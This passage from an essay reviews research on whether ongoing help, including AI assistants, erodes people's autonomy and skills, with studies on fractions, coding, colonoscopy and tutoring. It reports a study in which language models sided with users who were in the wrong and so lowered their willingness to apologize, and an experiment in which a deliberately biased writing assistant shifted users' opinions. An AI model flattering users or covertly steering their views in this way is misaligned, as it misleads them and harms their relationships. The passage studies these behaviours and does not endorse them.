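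They also consider "autonomy atrophy", in which patients and doctors might lose abilities by relying on the program. They recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would weaken people's memories, and reply that the benefits of writing have far outweighed any loss of memory. They think we should ask whether a person does better with the technology than without it. That is a good test when the program explains an operation or lists its risks. It is less convincing when the program helps decide what matters, because we need the patient's own judgment to tell which result was better for her.

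### The extended will

People also use standing support to carry out their decisions. *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson, 2009) uses the example of long multiplication. Each step of multiplying 43 by 87 is easy, but most people need pencil and paper to keep track of the partial results. Heath and Anderson think that practical reasoning depends on outside aids in the same way, and that experiments that seem to show people are irrational may instead show how badly they do without their usual aids.

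Their central case is procrastination, putting off something unpleasant despite knowing that the delay will make it worse and probably lead to regret. They describe it with the hyperbolic discounting model, in which a cost seems much smaller when it is slightly delayed, then shrinks more slowly with further delay.

Suppose Ruth has decided to turn down the job and has to tell the head nurse who recommended her. Telling her on Monday would cause Ruth 10 units of discomfort. Telling her on Tuesday would cause 12, because the head nurse would have started planning for Ruth's departure. Ruth discounts future discomfort by dividing it by one plus the number of days until she has to bear it. A week before that Monday, she weighs Monday's discomfort as 10/8, or 1.25, and Tuesday's as 12/9, or about 1.33, so she prefers Monday. On Monday itself, she weighs Monday's as 10 and Tuesday's as 12/2, or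 6, so she puts it off.

Ruth could rely on willpower when Monday comes, or she could book a meeting with the head nurse a week ahead, while Monday still looks better to her. Heath and Anderson think self-controlled people have often organized their lives so that they seldom need much willpower. Between 15 and 20 percent of adults call themselves chronic procrastinators, fewer than Heath and Anderson would expect from the research on discounting. Arrangements like Ruth's may be part of the reason.

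Some philosophers say that booking the meeting is a clever way to avoid having to use self-control. A Kantian might add that relying on such devices weakens the will. Heath and Anderson, however, give an example in which standing support built a skill, though nobody planned to withdraw it. Older Chinese merchants who have used an abacus for years can often do long calculations without one, sometimes while moving their fingers slightly, so that the aid is "not so much removed as absorbed." It probably helped that the merchants moved every bead themselves, since someone who types the numbers into a calculator gets only the answer.

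Ruth had already decided what to do when she booked the meeting. *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (Anderson, 2013) defines executive autonomy as a person's ability to carry out what she has autonomously chosen, and distinguishes it from the "legislative" side of autonomy. The idea of the extended will is a good argument for outside help with carrying out a choice, but help with making the choice needs a separate defense.

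### Dependence and power

Many disabled people live with help that nobody expects to end, and writers on disability have asked when such help takes away a person's control. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analyzes 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on technology and disabled people's social lives. In these papers, "autonomy" often meant doing things without help, while many disabled people wanted to rely on others in some matters and on themselves in others. Jang and colleagues argue that a person is dependent when somebody else imposes the terms on which she lives, whether or not she has help.

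Ruth's father can no longer dress himself. If an agency decides that a carer will put him to bed at seven, he is dependent in this sense. If he hires the carer himself and tells her to come at ten, he isn't, even though he needs just as much help undressing. He could also be dependent without a carer, if the agency made him spend fifty minutes on his buttons each morning to promote his independence. Jang and colleagues cite research in which wheelchair users sometimes found an assistive device more trouble than it was worth and preferred to have a carer do the task.

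On this view, the danger of ongoing support comes from the provider's power. Jang and colleagues also cite studies of people with intellectual disabilities who gained a sense of belonging from working with personal assistants but were vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes. Users of an AI assistant are in a similar position if the company that runs it can change its behavior or price overnight.

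The argument works best when the person knows what he wants. Ruth's father can direct his carer because he decides for himself what he wants done. If a helper also worked that out for him, he would be much less able to direct her. This doesn't mean that people who need such help can't be autonomous. Wilkinson and Levy mention that professionals in the UK have a legal duty to look for support that would let a patient make her own decision. But the helper has more power in these cases, because she can influence the wishes she is supposed to follow.

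### Nudges and boosts

Governments and employers also influence how people decide. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any option or making any of them much more expensive. A hospital nudges its nurses if it enrolls them in a pension plan unless they opt out. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which improve people's ability to make their own decisions.

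One well-known boost helps people understand medical tests. Suppose that 1 percent of women of a certain age have a disease, and that a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false positive for 9 percent of healthy women. Many people would conclude that a woman who tests positive is probably ill. The boost teaches people to picture 1,000 women instead, a method they can reuse for other tests. Ten of the women have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive have the disease, or about 9 percent.

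Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect the effect of a boost to last after the lesson is over, while a nudge usually stops working when someone goes back to presenting the options the old way. Boosts are therefore similar to scaffolding, though a boost may be the same lesson for everybody and scaffolding has to fit the learner.

A nudge can either decide for someone or support a decision of their own. When a hospital enrolls its nurses in a retirement plan by default, it substitutes its decision for that of a nurse who has never thought about retirement. If a nurse has wanted to save for years but never filled in the form, the default is standing support for her will. Wilkinson and Levy think nudges may be less troubling than many ethicists suppose, to the extent that they support a person's own decision. The hospital can't easily tell which nurses already want to save, so the same default will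 support some of them and decide for others.

### Four questions about erosion

These arguments show that help can last indefinitely without harming a person's autonomy. They don't show how to recognize lasting help that does harm it by weakening the skills she uses to govern her life. Four questions can help to identify such erosion:

- What can she do if the help stops?
- Did she choose the arrangement, and can she change it?
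- Can she judge the help and correct it?
- Is the skill one by which she forms her values?

Her unassisted performance is what she can do without the help. A drop when the help stops proves little, since nearly everyone multiplies worse without a pencil. We should compare her unassisted performance with what it would have been if she had never had the help.

Whether Ruth chose the arrangement matters because a provider can have power over her. But some supports serve people well even though they didn't choose them. Heath and Anderson suggest that society shares responsibility for maintaining public supports, perhaps including unchosen ones. Nobody asked Ruth whether job offers should have deadlines, but without one she might never answer. Being able to change the terms or leave usually matters more than having chosen the arrangement.

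A person who uses a tool well knows when to rely on it and when to question it. She can see that a shovel is damaged, and a radiologist can see that a patient didn't hold his breath during a scan. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) explain that help from AI can be harder to judge and correct because AI systems usually give no such sign when they fail. In the studies that Buijsman and colleagues reviewed, users who received explanations of AI outputs didn't get better at rejecting wrong answers. Another approach is to keep the person's work separate from the machine's. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. The screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practicing the whole skill.

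Buijsman and colleagues also explain why it matters to ask about values. They think a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she and the AI system now produce better code together than she used to produce alone. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious. A lost skill can often be recovered, sometimes just by working without the system. If someone's values change without her noticing, the change is harder to detect because she now judges things by the new values.

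They support this with an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a deliberately biased writing assistant. The opinions participants gave afterward tended to follow the assistant's bias, which most of them hadn't noticed. The experiment shows that opinions can shift without people noticing, but an opinion about social media is far from a person's deepest commitments, so it doesn't show how deep such shifts go.

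The answers to the four questions don't add up to a score. If the skill has little to do with a person's values, losing it is mainly a practical risk, which she can weigh like any other. But if she forms her values by using the skill, she also needs it to judge the assistant's help. For example, someone who is losing her ability to interpret her feelings is also becoming less able to notice when an assistant interprets them badly.

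### Navigation, dementia, a break-up and a planner

Allen and colleagues suggest that satellite navigation may weaken people's ability to find their way. Suppose Ruth could no longer drive across her own city without it. She chose to use it, can switch it off, and usually notices its mistakes because she ends up on the wrong street. She also picks the destinations. So she has lost a skill without losing much control over her life. An ambulance driver might need to keep the skill for her patients' sake, and could practice without the device, as pilots practice for emergencies.

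George is a retired carpenter with early dementia. He keeps notes on a tablet about his medicines, his neighbors' names, and his reasons for wanting to go on living at home. He would be lost within a day without the tablet, and memory is one of the skills people use to form their values. But his memory loss comes from the dementia rather than the tablet, and with his notes he can still reason about his life and act on his conclusions. His daughter might do him more harm by answering every question when a hint would be enough. Wilkinson and Levy observe that couples who divide up the remembering also prompt each other's memories.

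George is at risk because he can't check the notes. If his daughter thinks he would be safer in a care home and deletes the page about staying at home, he may never find out. An assistant that shortened his notes might drop the same page by accident. George can protect himself by deciding, while he still can, who may change the notes and who else should keep a copy.

Daniel wants to leave Priya after three years together, and he asks an assistant to write a kind but firm message. The draft says that he and Priya want different things from life. This sounds plausible, so he sends it, but when Priya asks what those things are, he has no answer. He asked for help with wording, and the assistant also gave him a reason. Many people work out why they are leaving while they struggle to write such a message. Daniel skipped that introspection, and without it he couldn't check whether the reason was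 true, even though he could read the draft before sending it. A single message won't weaken his skills, but if he makes a habit of this, he may end several relationships without learning what he wants from one.

If Daniel had already known his reasons and written a clumsy draft, and the assistant had only softened a cruel sentence, the help would have supported his communication skills without interfering with his introspection. The final message might have been almost the same.

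A daily planner that reminds Ruth on Thursday of what she decided on Sunday is a simple case of the extended will. A planner that sets her priorities is more worrying. Suppose it ranks her tasks by how promptly she has done similar ones. For eleven years she has covered other people's shifts at once and put off applying for training, so the program schedules the shifts first and the application last. She follows the plan, which gives the program more evidence that she prefers shifts. Each day's plan is sensible, and in most weeks she finishes everything planned, so she has no particular reason to question it. She chose the planner and could stop using it at any time, but she has let it set her priorities.

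Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", which means deliberately interrupting the smooth use of a system so that people stop to think. Ruth, for example, could rank her priorities every Sunday before the program arranges her week. Once a month, the program could show her the hours she had spent on each priority beside her ranking. She might find that she had put the training course first every Sunday since March and hadn't spent an hour on it.

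## What happens to task skills after help from AI

Nobody can observe what Ruth would be able to do today if she had never used an assistant, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign people to practice with an AI system or alone, then give everyone the same test without AI. If the groups perform differently, the help is the likely cause. Most of these experiments use tasks with right answers, such as fractions, programming and puzzles, so the results may not extend to decisions about one's own life.

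### Fractions with and without an assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 15 fraction problems to each of 354 Americans recruited online. About half had an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had supplied it with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and these participants did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems.

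While they had the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. On the last three problems, which they did without it, they solved 57 percent and the control group solved 74 percent, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). They also skipped 20 percent of these problems, compared with 11 percent in the control group. Liu and colleagues had told everyone that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they interpreted skipping as a lack of persistence rather than caution.

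This comparison was somewhat unfair because the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group 6 of 191.

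Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people and checked their ability on three easy problems before the practice. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing the solutions to those problems, and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant. Another experiment, with 201 people, used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the final three problems of each experiment.

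| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in every experiment, although the gap in the fairer fractions experiment was only 0.20 standard deviations. The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the difference in skipping in the repeated experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

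Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using an assistant. First, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, as they do with an assistant, and working alone then feels harder than it used to. Second, people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they may assume they can't solve it. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

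The payment also gave participants a reason to skip hard problems, since they earned the same fee however many they solved and skipping saved time. A student who needs to pass an exam has a reason to keep going that they lacked. Annoyance may also explain some of the skipping, because the AI group had just lost something valuable without warning, whereas the control group in the repeated experiment lost a list of solutions it had already seen.

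### Missing practice and losing a skill

Adults learned fractions over years at school, and ten minutes with an assistant is unlikely to undo that. More probably, the control group improved by working through the practice problems, and people who copied answers didn't. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against confusing losing a skill with failing to improve it. People who practiced with AI may do worse than people who practiced alone only because they learned less.

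In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) analyzed results from 124 people in a logic puzzle experiment. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes in which two of the three groups could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned one point for a solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

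All three groups improved between the two sessions they did alone. The group without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 more, and the group with cheap help 1.32 more. So cheap help seems to have slowed people's learning without making them worse than when they started. The difference between cheap help and no AI is uncertain, because it passed only a looser statistical test than researchers normally use. In the final session, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI.

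Slower learning can still be a problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half of the programmers had an assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17 percent lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the programs significantly faster on average.

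Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it ran into errors and had to fix them. The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding how the library works, which are skills a programmer needs to notice when an assistant's code is wrong. So a person who learns a subject mostly by delegating it may never be able to judge the help she receives. But the study used one library and one quiz, taken immediately after the task, and the AI group might have caught up after a week of using the library at work.

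The study that comes closest to showing the loss of an established skill is by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centers had introduced an AI system to help detect adenomas, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The data covered 1,443 examinations, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

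These doctors already had the skill, so missed learning can't explain the drop. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed between the periods. For example, if the centers began sending patients who were more likely to have adenomas to the rooms with AI, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining patients even if their skill hadn't changed. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skills this way. The result justifies a randomized trial, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse.

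Help from AI doesn't always leave people worse off. Trattner describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. They did better while they had the AI and no worse afterward, though they didn't seem to have learned from it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes, who tested 211 people under supervision. They found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

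### Who does the thinking

People in these experiments used their assistants in different ways. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. These people solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5 percent.

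Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. The gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who handed over the whole job were the fastest, at about 20 minutes, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Those who asked only about concepts scored 65 percent. The lowest scores, 24 percent on average, came from people who repeatedly had the assistant find and fix their errors. Although they took the longest, at 31 minutes, the assistant did the reasoning that the quiz tested.

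Wu and colleagues tried to measure this reasoning by calculating the share of time on each puzzle that a person worked before first asking for help. People who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more. Once the researchers adjusted for this share and initial ability, the number of requests made no difference. In their model, one extra minute of independent work out of twenty was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers later. The estimate is uncertain because its margin of error almost includes zero.

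These findings fit the distinction between substitution and scaffolding, but in each case people chose how to use the help. Someone who finds fractions hard is more likely to ask for the answer and more likely to fail the test. Liu and colleagues checked for this and found no significant differences between the groups on the three easy problems at the start. This is some evidence that the groups started out with similar skills, but someone who is good at fractions and someone who can barely manage them could do equally well on three easy problems. Those who chose not to use the assistant solved 89 percent of the final problems, more than the control group, which suggests that they were better at fractions to begin with.

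To separate the effect of the help from differences between people who ask for it and people who don't, researchers have to change how people use the assistant. Wu and colleagues did this by changing its price. The group that paid less asked for help about twice as often on average and learned somewhat less, though the difference in how often the groups asked also passed only the looser test. Other researchers have changed what the assistant provides.

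### Hints, answers and explanations

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary GPT-4 with a GPT-4 tutor that withheld direct answers. In the trial, 839 Turkish high school students practiced math with unrestricted GPT-4, with the tutor, or without AI (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on a test they took alone. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI.

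The tutor prevented the harm, as one would expect if students learn by doing the steps themselves. Surprisingly, though, students who solved more than twice as many practice problems learned no more than the others. Either the hints gave away enough of the solution that students learned less from each problem than they would have by solving it alone, or the extra problems taught them little they hadn't already learned. In both cases, anyone who judged the tutor by how well students practiced would greatly overrate it.

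An assistant may not need to withhold answers to prevent the harm. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave 704 people in the UK ten fraction problems for practice and six to do alone. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if the person explicitly asked for it. People who had this assistant, with nothing added, solved 62 percent of the final problems, compared with 65 percent for those without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer.

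Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask made people think twice. Telling people beforehand that they would take the final test alone may have mattered as much, because it gave anyone who cared about doing well a reason to practice. Liu's participants didn't know that they would lose the assistant. Maier and colleagues also planned for enough people to detect a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed harm as small as the 0.20 gap in Liu's repeated experiment.

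Whether people do the thinking at all may matter more than whether they do it before or after they see the answer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the best quiz scores, 86 percent, came from people who had the assistant write the code first and then asked questions until they understood it. But the 26 AI users were divided among six patterns of use, so each pattern included only a few people.

The other result is stronger because researchers assigned the conditions at random. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose suitable exercises for others. Suppose the AI recommends swimming for a man with bad knees, and most people would have said running. An ordinary explanation lists all the reasons swimming is suitable. A contrastive explanation says why swimming is better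 for him than running, which addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that mistake using a model of how an average person would answer.

People who got contrastive explanations became better at choosing exercises on their own than people who got ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. People who had to make their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation didn't learn significantly more than those who saw the recommendation at once, and they felt less competent and less autonomous. So people can still learn when they see the AI's answer first, provided the explanation addresses what they would otherwise have got wrong. The reported gain is over ordinary explanations, so it doesn't show that people learn more this way than by practicing without AI.

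### Showing people how they use the help

People find it hard to tell how much they have learned with an assistant. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had practiced with AI rated their success in a later round without it higher than the control group rated theirs, though they did not reliably do better. Among the 97 people who had used the AI, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it. So students who judge their progress by how well practice is going may overestimate how much they are learning.

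Maier and colleagues tested a remedy called metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each practice problem, a language model wrote a short note for some participants. The note described how the person had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to pay attention to on the next problem. It didn't tell them how much help to ask for, and they could still get complete answers from the assistant.

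People who got these notes asked for complete answers less often. They were about as likely as people without the notes to ask at least once, but after asking for one complete answer, they asked for another on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others. They also did better on the final test. Those who got only the notes solved 67 percent of the problems, compared with 62 percent for those who had the assistant alone.

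This evidence is modest. Maier and colleagues had announced in advance that they would test only for an improvement, and the difference in test scores would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual test, which allows for change in either direction. People with the notes also did about as well as people who had practiced without AI, so the notes may have prevented a loss without adding a gain. The notes were meant to help people judge their own knowledge, but they didn't make people significantly better at it. They may simply have reminded people that the point was to practice.

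Rewarding people for doing more themselves worked less well. In other groups, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no help or only guidance, five if the assistant had given an intermediate result, and one if it had given the complete answer. These people used the assistant less overall, but they didn't ask for significantly fewer complete answers or do better on the test. Because the points discouraged using the assistant, they may have avoided its useful explanations too.

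de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, doubts that such prompts would keep working. People learn to click past a warning they have seen many times, and they could learn to ignore a note about their study habits in the same way. He also raises the possibility that a professional who reflects only when a system prompts her will stop developing the habit of reflecting unprompted. The notes would then be a substitute for the self-monitoring that they were supposed to encourage. Maier and colleagues' participants saw them for ten problems, too few for either problem to show up.

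### Beyond a single session

Liu, Shen, Wu, Maier and their colleagues all tested people immediately after a session of an hour or less. An immediate test can exaggerate the harm if people are only out of practice or annoyed at losing the assistant. It can also miss harm that builds up slowly. De Jong notes that researchers have mostly evaluated prompts for reflection in single sessions too, so nobody knows how long their benefits last.

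Longer studies are harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the Turkish students had four ninety-minute sessions, which is longer than most studies but still a small part of a school year. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true and discussed them with an AI system. They judged better during the discussions. Over the four weeks, however, they got no better at judging claims before the AI helped them, and they got worse at judging new claims just after using it. The study had no group without AI, so the decline might have come from boredom or harder claims.

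Trattner also reports a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. They estimate that students who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. The researchers used differences in when students took up AI to separate its effect from other causes. This method works only if the students would otherwise have progressed similarly. If students turned to AI because they had begun to fall behind, the estimates would overstate AI's harm.

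The longest record, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of an AI-related practice style went with slower improvement. There was no such link among users who had taken part in elite contests that don't allow AI. Perhaps people who reach those contests use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to replace practice. The users chose their own practice styles, so it's also possible that very good programmers keep improving whatever tools they use.

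Longer experiments are possible. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes two experiments at a Chinese high school in which physics students got AI feedback on their homework for five weeks. A trial could last a school year and test students without AI at the end and again some months later. This could distinguish a brief dip in skill from a lasting loss and show how quickly a lost skill comes back. The Polish data end three months after the AI system arrived, so they don't show whether doctors whose detection rate had fallen would recover it after a month of examinations without the system.

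## What is known about AI's effect on self-knowledge, imagination and resolve

A researcher can't mark Ruth's decision about her job offer right or wrong, as they could her answer to a fractions problem. To find out whether an assistant had changed the skills she decides with, they would have to observe how well she interprets her feelings, thinks of options and keeps to a decision once the assistant is gone. Most researchers have recorded things that are easier to collect, such as how capable people feel, what they intend to do, or what they type into a chatbot. They have also studied Meyers' skills unevenly, with a fair amount of work on feelings and quarrels and very little on memory.

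### Understanding and calming one's feelings

For *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), Huang, Stodolska and Sultana collected posts from eleven Reddit communities. Four were for people who use AI companions or characters, and most of the others were about mental health or religion. After removing unrelated posts, they sorted the remaining 5,370 by theme.

Some people wrote that a chatbot had helped them understand themselves. One had felt emotionally numb and became more aware of their feelings over time after starting to open up to a chatbot. Another compared the chats to talking with a version of oneself and thought this helped people treat themselves more kindly. Others mainly wanted to calm down. Someone who saw a therapist only every month or two used AI to vent between appointments.

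Huang and colleagues interpreted these posts using self-determination theory, according to which people need to feel connected to others, capable, and in charge of their own actions. They concluded that chatbots can help people feel capable, but this feeling is often "provisional and potentially misleading." A person may put off professional help, or may cope only while the chatbot is available. In Meyers' terms, people can feel more able to manage their lives without having improved their skills of introspection or self-nurturing.

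A chatbot that only calms someone can still be useful as ongoing support, because a person who has slept makes better decisions the next day. The risk is that the support changes or ends. One person in the sample, who used AI alongside therapy to cope with anxiety and alcoholism, admitted depending on it and hoped it would never change.

Reddit posts show what some users believe happened to them, and Huang and colleagues had no way to check the accounts. Someone who tried a chatbot for a week and got nothing out of it is also less likely to post about it. The researchers say they weren't trying to produce results that apply to users in general.

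*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, published between 2013 and July 2025. Of these, 72 raise risks to people's agency and autonomy, and 48 raise risks to their confidence, reflection or sense of meaning. The risks appeared mainly in the papers' discussion sections, where authors often speculate about what might go wrong, so the counts show how often researchers worry about these risks, not how many studies found a loss of autonomy.

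Two studies in the review found opposite effects on confidence. Kollerup and colleagues studied chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. The users became more confident, but they overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and delayed seeking medical help. Fitzsimons and colleagues studied American teenagers who wrote college application essays with a language model. These essays were less meaningful to the teenagers and represented them less well than essays they wrote alone. Yet the teenagers thought the essays written with AI were better, and they lost confidence in their own abilities.

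Both results matter because self-trust helps only when it matches the quality of a person's judgment, and AI seems able to push it too high or too low. So a survey of whether people feel more capable doesn't measure whether they are.

A chatbot can also change the feeling that a person is trying to understand. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research on relationship advice from AI. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions. If Ruth complained to such a model about her brother, she might come away angrier with him and conclude that she had been furious for years.

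### Imagining other options

Psychologists often test imagination by asking people for unusual uses of a household object. After their main experiment, Akbulut and colleagues adapted this task by having an AI suggest uses for an object, some of them impossible, to see whether people would accept the impossible ones. This measures how critical people are of an AI's ideas, but not how many ideas they would have without it.

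To learn whether help from AI weakens imagination, researchers would have to take the AI away and then ask people for ideas. Even then, asking for uses for household objects would be an imperfect test of the skill Meyers describes, because someone who can think of twenty uses for a brick might still see only two possible answers to a job offer.

Several projects in *AI-Mediated Self* come closer to her idea that people "audition" conceptions of themselves. In one, researchers built AI clones of people as they might have been if their lives had gone differently. Participants feared that the clones would increase their regret and self-blame. Their fear is understandable, because a clone that became a musician at twenty doesn't give a fifty-year-old a new option. Such clones might strain people's self-nurturing skills without helping them imagine anything feasible.

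In another project, people read AI-generated letters written as if from their future selves, and saw the letters as representations of themselves. When they chatted with AI agents instead, they often thought of the agents as friends or counselors. This difference may affect how critically people respond. Ruth might argue with a counselor who assumed she would be a manager in ten years, but she may find it harder to question the same assumption in a letter from her future self.

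Poets who wrote with language models gave the models little credit but said the models' rigid, repetitive output spurred them to be more creative. These poets already had their own ideas to compare with the model's. Teenagers writing college essays were still working out who they were, and Fitzsimons and colleagues worried that they would absorb generic story templates. The two groups did different tasks in different studies, so the contrast only suggests that skilled people resist an assistant's ideas more easily. Neither study shows what participants could imagine for their own lives after they stopped using AI.

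### Flattery and the will to repair a quarrel

Volitional skills include being ready to admit a mistake, so an assistant that always takes the user's side could make her more likely to stick to one. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy."

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that every one of these people was in the wrong, but on average the models said the person was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

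Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a response that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Afterward, people in both experiments used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, put things right or change their behavior.

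| Experiment | Belief that they were right, flattering AI | Willingness to repair, flattering AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Own conflict | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

The flattering model reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship after a quarrel by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second, compared with the non-flattering model. But neither experiment had a group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the non-flattering model making people more willing to apologize than they would have been on their own. The experiments also measured only intentions, so we don't know whether anyone later tried to make up.

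Being less willing to apologize isn't always a failure of autonomy. Sharon showed resolve when she turned down her coaches, and someone whose family expects her to apologize for everything may need to do it less. It is more worrying that, in the conversations, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. People who talked to it had less information to correct themselves with, so their firmness probably wasn't the kind that Meyers values.

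This is an effect on one judgment, and the same person might apologize the next day after talking to a candid friend. Flattery would have damaged her skill if, after months of it, she handled a new quarrel badly without AI. People may well use a flattering model for that long, because participants rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

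There is less evidence about AI's effect on people's ability to carry out their own plans. Liu and colleagues found some signs that people gave up on problems sooner after losing an assistant, but someone who skips a fraction problem in a study that pays a flat fee may still keep a promise to herself. One Reddit user in Huang and colleagues' sample had chatted with an AI character for days until it affected their work. The user then told the character to hold them accountable for getting back to work, which made it easier to stop chatting. This is an example of what Heath and Anderson call the extended will, the use of outside support to stick to one's plans, and it depended on the user deciding what the limits should be.

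### Asking other people

An assistant might affect communication skills by replacing the people a user would otherwise ask. In the main experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The model drew on earlier conversations for some participants, on their survey answers for others, and on no personal information for the rest.

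Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use did more than personalization to change how close people felt to the model and how useful they thought it was. They also report that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek advice from humans. However, all three groups talked to an AI every day, so this influence might have come from spending five days thinking about their relationships or answering the same questions.

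Willingness to ask is also only part of the skill. An assistant that helped Ruth explain her problem clearly might make her better at asking people for help, even if she asked them less often.

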